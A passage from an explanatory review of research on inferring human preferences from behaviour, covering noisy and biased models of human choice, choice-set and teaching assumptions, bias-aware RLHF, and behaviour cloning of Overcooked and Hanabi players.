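In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found the same asymmetry in simulated navigation tasks. Assuming too high a $\beta$ made the inferred rewards much worse, while assuming too low a $\beta$ did little harm. They also prove that the probability of a suboptimal choice under the person's true reward falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. They advise assuming a lower $\beta$ when in doubt.

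A better option is to measure $\beta$. Ghosal and colleagues gave simulated people known goals, collected their feedback, and picked the $\beta$ that best explained it. With twenty pieces of feedback, five for each of four goals, the AI's inference was almost as accurate as that of an AI that knew the true $\beta$. The fitted $\beta$ also helped when the simulated people had systematic biases and when the test was repeated with real people.

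A $\beta$ measured on one task may not apply to another. The formula uses only the product of $\beta$ and the value, so doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves the behaviour unchanged, and a measured $\beta$ means little in a task whose rewards are on a different scale. People may also be noisier when they demonstrate a task than when they compare two finished attempts. In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were fairly rational, but less informative when people were very noisy.

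### Mistakes that lean one way

Noisy rationality treats mistakes as random slips, but many human mistakes lean in a predictable direction. *Human irrationality* contains a catalogue of such biases, organised around the Bellman equation for the value of a situation to someone who plans perfectly:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\left[r_\theta(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right].$$

A rational person takes the action with the highest expected sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. Under noisy rationality, she doesn't always take the best action, but she is more likely to take better ones. Each of the other biases changes a different part of this calculation, and each can lead an AI that expects only random mistakes to a different wrong conclusion.

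| Departure | What changes in her planning | What the AI may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sightedness | The discount factor $\gamma$ is too low, or she looks only a few steps ahead | She does not want the distant reward |
| Illusion of control | Likely outcomes look more certain than they are, so an 80% chance may feel like 94% | She does not mind the accidents she failed to expect |
| Optimism | Good outcomes look more likely than they are | The prize matters more to her, or the danger less, than it does |
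| Loss aversion | Losses weigh more than gains of the same size | Losses hurt her more than they do |
| Attention to peaks | The best moment counts, and the total does not | She does not care how long a good experience lasts |

In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one is too many steps away for her to consider. A noisily rational person would choose the small one only if the two rewards were nearly equal, so an AI that assumes she is noisily rational concludes that they are nearly equal.

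False beliefs about how the world works have a similar effect. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander with the landing pad in different places. The players underestimated gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. An AI that assumed they were skilled pilots would conclude that they were aiming for a spot closer to where they crashed.

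Loss aversion is a harder case because someone who overweights losses behaves exactly like a perfect planner for whom losses really are that bad. More observation cannot distinguish the two, for the same reason that behaviour alone does not reveal a goal. The designer therefore has to decide whether loss aversion is a mistake for the AI to correct or part of what the person wants.

Some people act suboptimally because they are still learning what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* showed that an assistant that overlooks this can do harm. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask how much an observer can learn about such a person's preferences. They first consider a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss compared with always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. If a person is choosing among restaurants, an AI can assume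 that her latest choice is her favourite, and over time its recommendations will be almost as good as her own choices. But they prove that no method is guaranteed to recover how much she likes the other restaurants. For example, if she settles on a Thai restaurant, she will keep choosing it whether the Indian one is a close second or she can't stand it.

The AI can learn more about her preferences if she gradually becomes noisily rational, with a $\beta$ the AI knows. She then still goes to the other restaurants now and then, and more often to the ones she likes more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that counting her visits eventually reveals how much more she likes each restaurant than the others.

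### When irrational behaviour is more informative

Noise in people's choices can show how strong their preferences are. Suppose three people value tea above coffee by 1, 2 and 3 points. If they were perfectly rational, all three would choose tea every day and look identical. At $\beta = 1$, they choose tea on 73%, 88% and 95% of days. These rates let an AI tell the three apart, but only if it knows $\beta$, because a gap of 2 at $\beta = 1$ produces the same behaviour as a gap of 1 at $\beta = 2$.

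Systematic biases can be informative in the same way. One test in *Human irrationality* simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four equally likely settings of what the driver cared about. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the AI's uncertainty barely fell, from 1.386 to 1.383 on a logarithmic measure that is 0 when the AI is certain of the truth. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough. This worse driving revealed more about what the driver cared about, so the AI's uncertainty fell to 0.690, and the typical probability it gave to the true setting rose from 25% to 50%.

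The same pattern appeared in 20 small random environments, where the AI chose between 64 possible rewards. Every bias except loss aversion had at least one setting that made behaviour more informative than perfect planning, given enough data. But many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference harder. The AI also knew exactly which bias each simulated person had and how strong it was, which no real assistant does.

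When the AI instead assumed that everyone was noisily rational, its inferences became far worse, and this effect was much larger than any difference between the biases themselves. In some cases it would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its starting belief that all 64 possible rewards were equally likely, because after watching her it typically gave her true reward a probability below 1/64.

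This result conflicts less than it seems to with the experiment by Shah and colleagues in the previous section, where assuming noisy rationality still earned 79.7% of the possible reward, because the two experiments measured different things. An AI can plan well with a roughly correct reward even if it gives the exact reward a tiny probability, and the logarithmic measure penalizes confident errors heavily. The AI in the random environments also assumed $\beta = 10$. Ghosal and colleagues found that a fitted $\beta$ helped even with biased people, so part of the damage may come from that confident setting rather than from the formula itself.

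An imperfect model was enough for the AI to avoid most of the damage. In many cases, an AI that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. An AI that correctly assumed the person was short-sighted, but used the wrong formula for it, also did better. For a designer, a rough idea of which way people err may therefore be more useful than a precise estimate of how noisy their choices are.

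### How far a nearly correct model can mislead

No model of human choice will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would have to answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. The practical question is how much a small error in the model affects the inferred reward. If the effect is also small, designers can make progress by improving their models, but if it can be huge, inferring rewards from behaviour may never be safe. Skalse and Abate add that errors in the inferred reward matter less when the AI only has to imitate people, because a wrong reward is then harmless if it produces the right behaviour.

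Hong and colleagues prove one result in each direction. In both, the distance between the true person and the model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the model's probabilities always match the person's and grows when the person does things to which the model gave low probability.

Their negative result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any assumed model, any set of observed actions and any distance, however small, there is a possible person within that distance of the model whose true reward is very far from the one the AI infers. The squared distance between the two rewards is more than half the largest possible, even though the observed actions are the ones this person is most inclined to take.

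Hong and colleagues illustrate the proof with someone who picks a number between 0 and 1. Her reward depends on $\theta$, so she prefers low numbers when $\theta$ is near 0 and high numbers when it is near 1. The AI assumes she is noisily rational, sees her pick 1, and infers that $\theta$ is about 1. But suppose that people with $\theta$ near 0 are a billion times more likely to pick from a tiny interval next to 1 than the model predicts. Then her choice is strong evidence that $\theta$ is near 0. If the interval is narrow enough, this quirk hardly changes her overall behaviour. At a width of $10^{-12}$, for instance, she picks from it fewer than once in a thousand choices, and the divergence from the model is below 0.01.

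This person is constructed around the particular action the AI happened to see, and Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice. The same construction also cannot be used in a game like Overcooked, which has only six actions and no intermediate ones.

Their positive result needs two main conditions. The data must single out one true reward, which the previous section showed is often not the case. The second condition, *strong log-concavity*, is that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downward everywhere by at least some amount $c > 0$. In plain terms, if raising a reward makes someone less inclined to take an action, raising it further must not make her more inclined again. When both the person and the model satisfy this,

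$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\right],$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true reward, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, $\pi^*$ the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed one. The left side averages over the data the AI might receive, and the right side over the situations the person actually gets into. With $c = 1$ and an average divergence of 0.02, the average squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.2.

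The second condition can fail in ordinary tasks, even though it sounds natural. Hong and colleagues give the example of a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move when the reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The bound is also too loose to be useful when $c$ is close to zero, which happens when behaviour barely changes with the reward, as with the driver who planned seven steps ahead.

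They also bound the divergence that particular biases cause. For false beliefs about how the world works, it is at most

$$\frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward and $\Delta_P$ the largest error in the person's beliefs about what follows an action. The bound for short-sightedness has a similar form. In one of their own grid tasks, with five actions, a largest reward of 3 and $\gamma = 0.98$, the number in front of $\Delta_P$ is 75,000. So the formula shows that the harm grows at most in proportion to the false belief, but it does not show that the harm is small.

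The experiments give more reason for optimism. In three grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, mild biases in simulated people led to mild errors in the inferred reward. For the test with real players, Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the ten people and treated it as the true human. The reward error shrank as they moved the AI's assumed model step by step from near-perfect play towards that policy. But this tests only one way to improve a model, which is to blend it directly with the right answer. A designer who improves a theory of human choice does not know the right answer and may fix one error while introducing another.

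### Options the person did not have

An AI also has to assume what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she has not noticed a cheaper, larger pack nearby. She effectively had one option, so her purchase is not evidence of which pack she prefers. If a robot assumes that she compared the two packs, that $\beta = 5$, and that the packs differ in value by 1, it becomes 99.3% sure that she prefers the smaller, more expensive one.

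Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated routes across grids containing lava. They gave the AI various wrong lists of the routes these people could have taken, then compared its results with those of an AI that knew the real options. A negative number in the table means that the AI with the wrong list did better.

| Best route | The AI's list of options | Average reward lost |
|---|---|---|
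| Open to the person and on the AI's list | Too short | 0.04 |
| Open to the person and on the AI's list | Too long | −0.04 |
| Open to the person and on the AI's list | Some missing, some added | −0.001 |
| Only on the AI's list | Too long | 0.228 |
| Only on the AI's list | Some missing, some added | 2.059 |

The first two rows mirror each other because of a theorem that gains and losses cancel exactly if the person would make the same choice from either list and each pair of lists is equally likely in either order. The median loss was 0 in every row. The high average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, the largest of which was 24.7.

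The AI gets a person's preferences badly wrong when she picks the best of several bad routes but it assumes her other options were all better. Suppose both of her routes are long and cross lava, and she takes the one with slightly less lava. If the AI assumes she turned down shorter and safer routes, it concludes that she likes long routes and lava, when she actually dislikes both.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards long lists, since a long list is more likely to include the bad routes that the person turned down. This advice does not help with the peanut shopper, where the robot's mistake was to include a pack she had not seen. In the experiment, long lists did well when the best option was open to the person and led to some loss when it was not. They also propose that the AI could check its list with the person when a choice looks strange.

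### Is the person teaching or just acting?

People who know that an AI is learning from them may act differently to teach it, as the paperclip maker in the first section did. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether an AI should assume this. A *literal* person simply pursues her goal, and a *pedagogic* person chooses actions that inform the AI. The AI can interpret either person as literal or pedagogic.

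In their example, a robot starts out certain that it may walk on the pavement and assigns a probability of 1/2 to being allowed on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person uses grass or pavement equally often, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. When the robot sees someone on the pavement, its probability that grass is allowed falls to 1/3 if it assumes she is literal and to 0 if it assumes she is pedagogic. If she is literal and grass is allowed, she takes the pavement half the time, and a robot that assumes she is pedagogic then becomes certain that grass is forbidden. A robot that assumes a pedagogic person is literal also errs, but only by being less certain than it could be.

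Milli and Dragan prove that this holds in every common-payoff game. From the highest shared payoff to the lowest, with ties possible, the four pairings are:

1. a teaching person and a pedagogic robot;
2. a teaching person and a literal robot;
3. a literal person and a literal robot;
4. a literal person and a pedagogic robot.

Each robot is the best response to the kind of person it is designed for, so the other robot cannot do better with that person. A person who teaches also does at least as well with the literal robot as a person who doesn't. The pedagogic robot therefore has the best outcome with people who teach and the worst with people who don't. Designers should choose it if they are sure that users teach in the way the model describes, but the literal robot is safer if they are not.

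Data from 60 people favoured the literal robot more strongly than the theorem requires. The participants crossed grids where each of three tile colours was either safe or cost points, and the robot had to work out from their routes which colours were safe. Some participants knew that a learner would study their route and earn them a bonus. Even when people were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, though that difference could be chance. The pedagogic robot had done better in simulations where the simulated people followed the pedagogic model exactly.

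One reason is that people vary, and the pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This drop was too small to explain the result with real people, who must also have departed from the model in ways nobody had identified.

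Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people better did not help either. Milli and Dragan prove that better prediction can even make inference worse. Their example can be restated with nine cooks, three making stew and six making salad. Two stew makers start with potatoes and one with carrots. Two salad makers start with carrots and four with lettuce. A model that matches these proportions exactly, but assumes both dishes are equally common, gives even odds of stew and salad when a cook starts with carrots. A second model makes the same assumption and also wrongly has two thirds of salad makers starting with carrots. It predicts the cooks less well, but it gives the correct 2/3 chance of salad after carrots because its two errors offset each other. Correcting only one of two mistakes can therefore make an AI's inferences less accurate.

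### Rationality that varies from one answer to the next

Noisy rationality also underlies chatbot training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns scores that explain their choices. The language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. The standard assumption is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta(r_A - r_B)})$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores and $\beta$ is the same for every comparison.

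Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested this assumption on feedback with systematic errors. For questions known to trigger cognitive biases, they paired a sound answer with a biased one and simulated people who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained on these simulated preferences with a fixed $\beta$ gave the sound answer about 1.7% of the time, down from 42.4% before training. No fixed value they tried did noticeably better.

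This is because, when three quarters of the labels favour the biased answer, the formula's best-fitting scores place it $\ln 3/\beta$, or about $1.1/\beta$, above the sound one. Changing $\beta$ changes the size of that gap but not which answer scores higher. Lowering $\beta$ keeps an AI from reading too much into random slips, as in the stew example, but it doesn't help when most of the evidence favours the wrong answer.

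Horter and colleagues therefore gave each comparison its own $\beta$. A language model acting as a judge estimated the probability $D$ that the chosen answer reflected a bias, and they set

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\tau - D)}},$$

where $\tau$ is the level of suspicion at which a label starts to lose influence and $k$ is how sharply it does so. With three biased labels for each sound one, the sound answer comes out ahead once its labels have more than three times the $\beta$ of the biased ones. The trained model then gave the sound answer 67.6% of the time. With five biased labels for each sound one, it still managed 53.5%.

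The method works only where the judge can recognise the bias. Compared with a fixed $\beta$, the share of sound answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most 1 point for the four on which its accuracy was close to chance. Horter and colleagues also used 20 annotated examples of each bias to find the kinds that the judge consistently got backwards, and reversed its judgments for those. All the biased labels were simulated, so it is unclear how well the judge would do with real people, whose errors are less regular.

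The questions in this test had right answers, but many requests to an assistant do not, and a judge that discounts someone's stated preference as a bias may be overruling what she wants. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism. Their result shows that one fixed $\beta$ can fail badly, but the replacement still depends on someone deciding which choices count as errors, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

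*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes inferring rewards without a theory of choice. It says that inference from behaviour can be very brittle when the assumed model is wrong, and suggests training a system to infer reward directly from behaviour, using examples in which the reward is known. Such a system could pick up biases that nobody has named, but it needs tasks with known rewards, as did one of Shah and colleagues' methods.

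## Assumptions learned from recordings of people

Instead of relying on a theory of human choice, a designer can record people doing the task and train a model to predict what they do. The designer doesn't have to explain why people pause, take detours or pick up the wrong dish. But the model doesn't reveal what people want, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave, so the approach works best for tasks with a known goal, such as Overcooked.

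### Cloning a player

*Behaviour cloning* means training a model to predict people's recorded actions from the situations they were in. Carroll and colleagues cloned Overcooked players in four steps:

1. They recorded pairs of people playing together online for about 1,200 timesteps per game. They discarded games that scored no more than roughly what one person could manage alone, which left 12 to 17 games per kitchen.
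2. They split each game into two single-player recordings, and each recording into pairs of a situation $s_i$ and the action $a_i$ that the player took.
3. They described each situation with 64 numbers chosen by hand, such as where the nearest onion was relative to the player.
4. They trained a small neural network to give a probability for each of the six possible actions.

Training adjusts the network to lower the *cross-entropy loss*,

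$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \hat\pi_H(a_i \mid s_i),$$

where $\hat\pi_H$ is the clone's policy and $N$ the number of recorded actions. A clone that gives every action a probability of 1/6 has a loss of 1.79, and one that gives the action people actually took a probability of 1/2 each time has a loss of 0.69. The loss is lowest when the clone's probabilities match how often people take each action. If players in some situation reach for a dish seven times out of ten, the clone should learn a probability of 0.7.

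The clones sometimes repeated one action endlessly, such as walking into each other. Carroll and colleagues added a rule that makes a clone act at random once it has stayed in the same position for three timesteps. In Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, most clones paired with copies of themselves then scored about as well as an average human player. They scored much lower in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

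For each kitchen, Carroll and colleagues randomly divided the games into two halves and trained a separate clone on each half, so each clone learned from only about eight games. One clone served as the partner model for training the AI, and the other, the *human proxy*, stood in for people when testing it. From several versions of each, they picked a proxy that scored slightly higher than the partner model, because a clone usually plays worse than the people it imitates.

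### Training an AI to play with the clone

Once the clone replaces the unknown human policy, its choices become part of how the kitchen works, so the game has only one decision-maker, as in the first section. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can then search for a best response by having the AI play many rounds with the clone and gradually shifting the AI's policy towards actions that lead to more soup.

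In most kitchens, an AI that trained with a competent clone from the beginning learned to stand back while the clone earned points alone. Carroll and colleagues therefore began with self-play and gradually replaced the AI's copy of itself with the clone, except in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can score alone and an idle AI earns nothing.

They compared the resulting agent with five others.

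| Agent | How it works | What it expects of its partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Trains with a copy of itself | Another copy |
| Population training | Trains in a group of three agents, whose worst member is regularly replaced by an altered copy of the best | Another member of the group |
| Imitation | Plays as the clone does | Nothing explicit |
| Human-aware | Learns a best response to the clone | The clone |
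| Joint planner | Plans the best moves for both players, and plans again after each step | A near-optimal player |
| Planner with a clone | Plans its own moves around the clone's most likely actions | The clone |

### Results with the proxy and with people

Self-play and population training produced agents that scored very well with each other but far lower with the proxy, where they struggled to match the imitation agent. The human-aware agent did much better with the proxy. It came closer to the score of a reference agent trained with the proxy itself, whose score shows how well an agent could do with a perfect model of its partner.

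Carroll and colleagues could test the planners in only two kitchens, and the results were more complicated. The joint planner lost most of its advantage when paired with the proxy, largely because it planned for a fast, efficient partner and the proxy was slow. A planner given the proxy's exact policy did well, but the planner that used the other clone as its model of the partner often got stuck in a loop and scored little or nothing.

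The loops arose because both players always took the action they rated highest, since planning around random behaviour took too much computation. If the planner waits for its partner to step aside, as its model predicts, but the partner stays put, nothing in the kitchen changes, so both make the same choices at every later timestep. Any randomness in either player could have broken the deadlock. A small error in the partner model therefore did far more harm here than in reinforcement learning, where the clone's randomness had exposed the agent to more than one response.

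Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. Each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent: self-play, population training or human-aware. The human-aware agent scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. The type of agent had a significant effect on scores in an analysis of variance, which compares differences between agents with the variation among players ($F(2,224) = 6.49$, $p < .01$). The human-aware agent scored significantly higher than self-play ($p = .01$) and population training ($p < .01$). In Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, it scored higher with people than people scored with each other.

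The players' behaviour suggests where the gain came from. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot, so it waited there while the human filled the bottom one. The human-aware agent used both pots. In Coordination Ring, the other agents usually expected traffic to run in one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The human-aware agent kept to the shorter route when it carried a plate, but tended to follow the human's direction when it carried onions.

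The statistical evidence is weaker than it appears in the main figures. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 rounds by hand, including broken recordings and rounds in which players mostly watched the AI or got in its way, perhaps to see what would make it fail. When the uncooperative rounds were included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance ($p = .06$), though the advantage over population training remained. One reviewer of the paper noted that the error bars were clearly apart in only two kitchens, and another pointed out that because the kitchens were played in a fixed order, learning in one could affect the next.

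### Why the advantage was smaller with people

The proxy was an easier test for the human-aware agent than a person was. It was trained on games from the same pool as the agent's partner model and used the same kind of network, so the two models probably resembled each other more than either resembled a new player. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the partner model was poor, so the agent trained with it had poor expectations of how its partner would act.

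People also adapted to the agents, which the proxy could not do. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always delivered soup by the same route, even when someone stood in the way, so people learned to keep clear. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this adaptation helped the self-play agents most, because their fixed habits gave people more to learn. The human-aware agent already accommodated its partner, so people needed to adjust less.

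Part of the difference between the published scores with the proxy and with people may arise because the two tests used slightly different agents. After the study with people, Carroll and colleagues improved the training settings and updated the simulation results, but did not repeat the study with the better agents.

### Knowledge of people or practice with variety

Carroll and colleagues also consider a rival explanation, that training with a clone helps because the clone behaves more randomly than a self-play agent. The AI therefore meets more varied situations, which alone might make it a better partner, whether or not the clone resembles a person.

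They doubt this for two reasons. First, population training should also make agents more robust, but it produced the same failures. Second, a planner can work out what to do from any situation, familiar or not, yet the joint planner still did badly with the proxy. The first reason is weak because the population had only three agents, all with the same type of network. The planners are better evidence, because a planner given the proxy's exact policy did well without any practice in unusual situations, so knowing the partner did help in that case.

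Carroll and colleagues nevertheless accept that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost points. Gessler and colleagues' experiment with varied starts, described in the first section, supports this for AI partners. The human-aware agent was also among the released agents that got stuck when a person left plates on several counters, so a clone learned from eight games had evidently not prepared it for everything people do.

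Carroll and colleagues proposed testing the idea further by training one agent on arbitrary kitchens. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, without using human recordings for training. They first trained agents with copies of themselves across many generated kitchens. They then trained a new agent with a varied group of these agents as partners, and also trained it to predict the next situation. In a study with 73 people, the new agent scored significantly higher than five alternatives in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, two kitchens that were not part of its training.

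Training in varied situations alone did not prepare agents for new partners. In a separate task, two agents earned a reward only if both went to the same one of two goals and stayed there. Agents trained with copies of themselves across many layouts handled new layouts well. But when the partner was also new, they earned only about half as much as the agent trained with varied partners. They had still formed conventions that the new partner did not share.

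Zhang and colleagues' comparison with people did not include an agent trained with a clone, so it does not show whether recordings would add anything to such broad training. Fictitious Co-Play, which the next section covers, used no human data and still beat agents trained with cloned partners. Carroll and colleagues' result therefore supports training an agent with a rough clone of a person over training it with a copy of itself, but it does not show that recordings of people are necessary.

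### Errors outside the recorded situations

A clone learns what people do in the situations they reached. One odd move may put it in a situation that nobody recorded, where its next move is less reliable. Errors can therefore compound, and *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues, 2019, on human-robot interaction) raises the concern that the total prediction error can grow with the square of the number of steps.

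Suppose a clone has a 1% chance of error at each step in a familiar situation. If it recovered immediately after each error, it would average half an error in 50 steps and one in 100. If its first error made every later action wrong too, it would average about 11 wrong actions in 50 steps and 37 in 100. Real clones fall between these extremes, so a clone with a low error rate on recorded situations can still play poorly over a whole game.

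Training an AI as a best response to a clone of human players makes the clone's errors in unfamiliar situations a bigger problem. Reinforcement learning favors any behavior that raises the score, including steering the clone into unfamiliar situations where it happens to act in a way that helps the AI. A person might act differently there. The usual remedy is to record people playing with the current AI, retrain the clone on the new games, and repeat. The recordings then better match the situations the AI creates, but people have to play with a succession of unfinished agents.

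A model of people can fail often even when it is learned from a very large set of recordings. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) cloned players of Hanabi, a cooperative card game based on hints, from recordings of 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games. A perfect game scores 25, and three mistakes end the game with a score of 0. When the clones played with copies of themselves, the two-player clones scored 0 in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player clones in 76% and 66%. People rarely get into such bad positions, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from them.

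A clone also never learns from playing with the AI. Some clones, including the Hanabi ones, use the history of the game and can respond when a partner does something unusual, but only as people responded to other people. Players may gradually discover how to work with a particular AI, but recordings made before that AI existed contain no examples of them doing so.

### How much data a learned model needs to beat a theory

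A theory of choice needs less data than a clone because it leaves less to learn. Choudhury and colleagues measured this trade-off with simulated drivers. A robot car started behind a driver and earned the most reward by edging the driver out of its way. They chose this selfish goal to make prediction difficult, not to model good driving.

The theory assumed that the driver can see the robot's plan, plans five steps ahead, and maximizes a weighted sum of features such as progress and distance from other cars. The robot had to learn only the weights from examples. The alternative was a neural network that predicted the driver's actions without assuming anything about the driver's goals.

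When the driver behaved exactly as the theory assumed, the network needed about 100 times as much data as the theory and still did slightly worse. The robot never passed the driver when its network had learned only from examples collected in advance. The network did nearly as well as the theory only when it kept collecting new data while the robot drove.

Choudhury and colleagues then changed the driver but left the theory as it was.

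| Change in the simulated driver | What happened |
|---|---|
| Had blind spots, disliked cars in them, or moved away early from a car that might change lanes | The theory stayed ahead |
| Could not steer or accelerate as sharply | Both did worse, and the theory stayed ahead |
| Judged closeness differently in front and to the side | The network overtook the theory after 900 samples |
| Planned one step ahead | The network overtook the theory after 500 samples |
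| Panicked and stopped when a car came close behind | The network did far better |

The first row is only weak evidence that the theory tolerates errors, because those changes hardly mattered in this task. For instance, the robot approached from behind, so it was almost never in the driver's blind spot. The network did better only when the driver behaved differently enough from the theory. Even then, it could need several hundred interactions with an unfinished robot, which may be too many to collect from real drivers.

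The crossover also depends on the task. In a revised version under the same title, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) replaced the test because many wrong predictions in the old one still led to the right plan. If the robot wrongly expected the driver to move aside, it went ahead, and the driver did move aside. In the new task, two trucks blocked the road ahead, and the robot did best by merging in front of a driver in the left lane, who would slow down to make room.

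Here the network failed even when it learned from its own drives. It did not initially predict that the driver would yield, so the robot waited and merged behind. Its data therefore contained no examples of a driver yielding, and more data of the same kind did not correct the prediction. The theory predicted from the start that a driver who wants to avoid collisions will slow down. The network matched the theory's performance only when the researchers added examples of successful merges, and it needed about ten times as much data.

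Unlike in the earlier version, the network never outperformed the theory, even when the theory was wrong. Swamy and colleagues attribute this partly to luck. The theory overestimated how much an aggressive driver would slow down, so the robot merged boldly. This offset an error in the robot's planner, which planned only a few steps ahead and would otherwise have been too timid. They expect a network with the right data to perform better in general.

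In both versions, the kind of data matters as well as the amount. A recording of ordinary traffic may contain thousands of cars but no example of how someone reacts to the manoeuvre a robot is considering. A theory can predict that reaction, though the prediction may be wrong. Both versions used only simulated drivers, so the sample counts are not estimates for real roads.

Research on Hanabi, a harder game, gives a rough idea of how much recorded play is involved. Dizdarević and colleagues tested agents with proxies for human players built from their full collection of games, but gave most agents only a small public sample of those games.

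| Agent in two-player Hanabi | Human games used | Average score with the proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 1,858 | 2.12 |
| Best response to a clone | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Agent trained without human games | 0 | 21.04 |
| Best response to a clone | 101,096 | 22.59 |

In Hanabi, as in Overcooked, a best response to a very poor clone of human players did far better than the clone itself. But when the clone learned from fewer than 2,000 games, the best response still did worse than a method that used no human games. With the full data it did better, but its clone had learned from the same games as the proxies it was tested with, an advantage it would not have with strangers. Those games also came from a single website whose players share a set of conventions, so people who learned Hanabi elsewhere might be harder partners.

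### Starting from competent play

A designer with few recordings can combine them with a weak assumption about how people behave. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) assumes only that people are closer to optimal than to random. An ordinary clone starts as a network with random settings, so it has to use scarce human data to learn that onions go in pots. Yang and colleagues instead started from an agent that already played well, and used the human data to learn how people differ from it.

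The researchers first trained an agent to play with copies of itself in about 1.5 million small kitchens. They then copied its network and trained the copy further on people's recorded actions, as in ordinary behaviour cloning. In one variant, they allowed only the last layer of the network to change during this step. Finally, they trained an AI to play with the clone.

The people in this experiment were simulated. The recordings covered 40 games in 40 kitchens, about 32,000 timesteps in all, and the tests used five other kitchens. Unlike the clones from 2019, these clones had to take the complete state of the kitchen as input instead of hand-chosen features, which would be hard to design for so many layouts.

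The ordinary clone delivered no soup in any of the five test kitchens. The clones that started from good play did deliver soup, and their scores were much closer to those of the simulated person. An AI trained with one of these clones also earned the highest score in almost every kitchen, though sometimes by a small margin. An AI trained with the ordinary clone did worse than one trained by plain self-play, so a bad enough model of people can be worse than assuming that people play optimally.

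The cross-entropy loss barely reflected this difference. It was 1.60 for the ordinary clone, 1.70 for the clone that started from good play, and 1.61 for the variant with most layers fixed. The simulated person waited about half the time, as real players do in this fast game, and the ordinary clone had lowered its loss mainly by predicting even more waiting. A model can thus predict individual actions about as well as other models and still be useless as a practice partner. Similarly, in Hanabi, the clone trained on 1,858 games predicted human moves better than any other agent with that data limit but scored only 2.12.

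The test was favourable to Yang and colleagues' method because their simulated person behaved much like a good player with delays added, picking sensible tasks, moving efficiently and pausing at random. They report similar results from preliminary tests with two other simulated people, including one that also made mistakes in its movements and choice of task. Real people may have habits that differ more from optimal play, such as a fixed preference for one side of the kitchen, and the method would need larger corrections to account for them.

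### Testing with a clone instead of a person

A proxy costs almost nothing to run, never tires and behaves the same way for every agent. These advantages have made it a common substitute for people in early testing. But if a clone is too weak or too brittle, an agent can score poorly because of the clone's failures.

Dizdarević and colleagues made their Hanabi proxies more robust by training each clone further with copies of itself while penalizing departures from its original behaviour. The share of two-player games that scored 0 fell to 0.1% or less. The proxies still predicted the exact human action 63% of the time, 3 to 8 percentage points below the clones they came from, and gave hints about as often as people did. Dizdarević and colleagues keep the proxies on a server and allow each registered agent 1,000 games, so that developers cannot tune their agents to the proxies' quirks.

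These checks compare the proxies with recordings of people playing other people, so they don't show whether an agent that does well with a proxy will do well with a person. Dizdarević and colleagues say the final test has to be direct play with humans. Some evidence from Overcooked is encouraging. The agent that Zhang and colleagues favoured scored highest with cloned players and then with real ones. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) reports the same pattern for its own agent, which earned the most with a cloned player and, with people, earned 22% to 47% more than a rival method.

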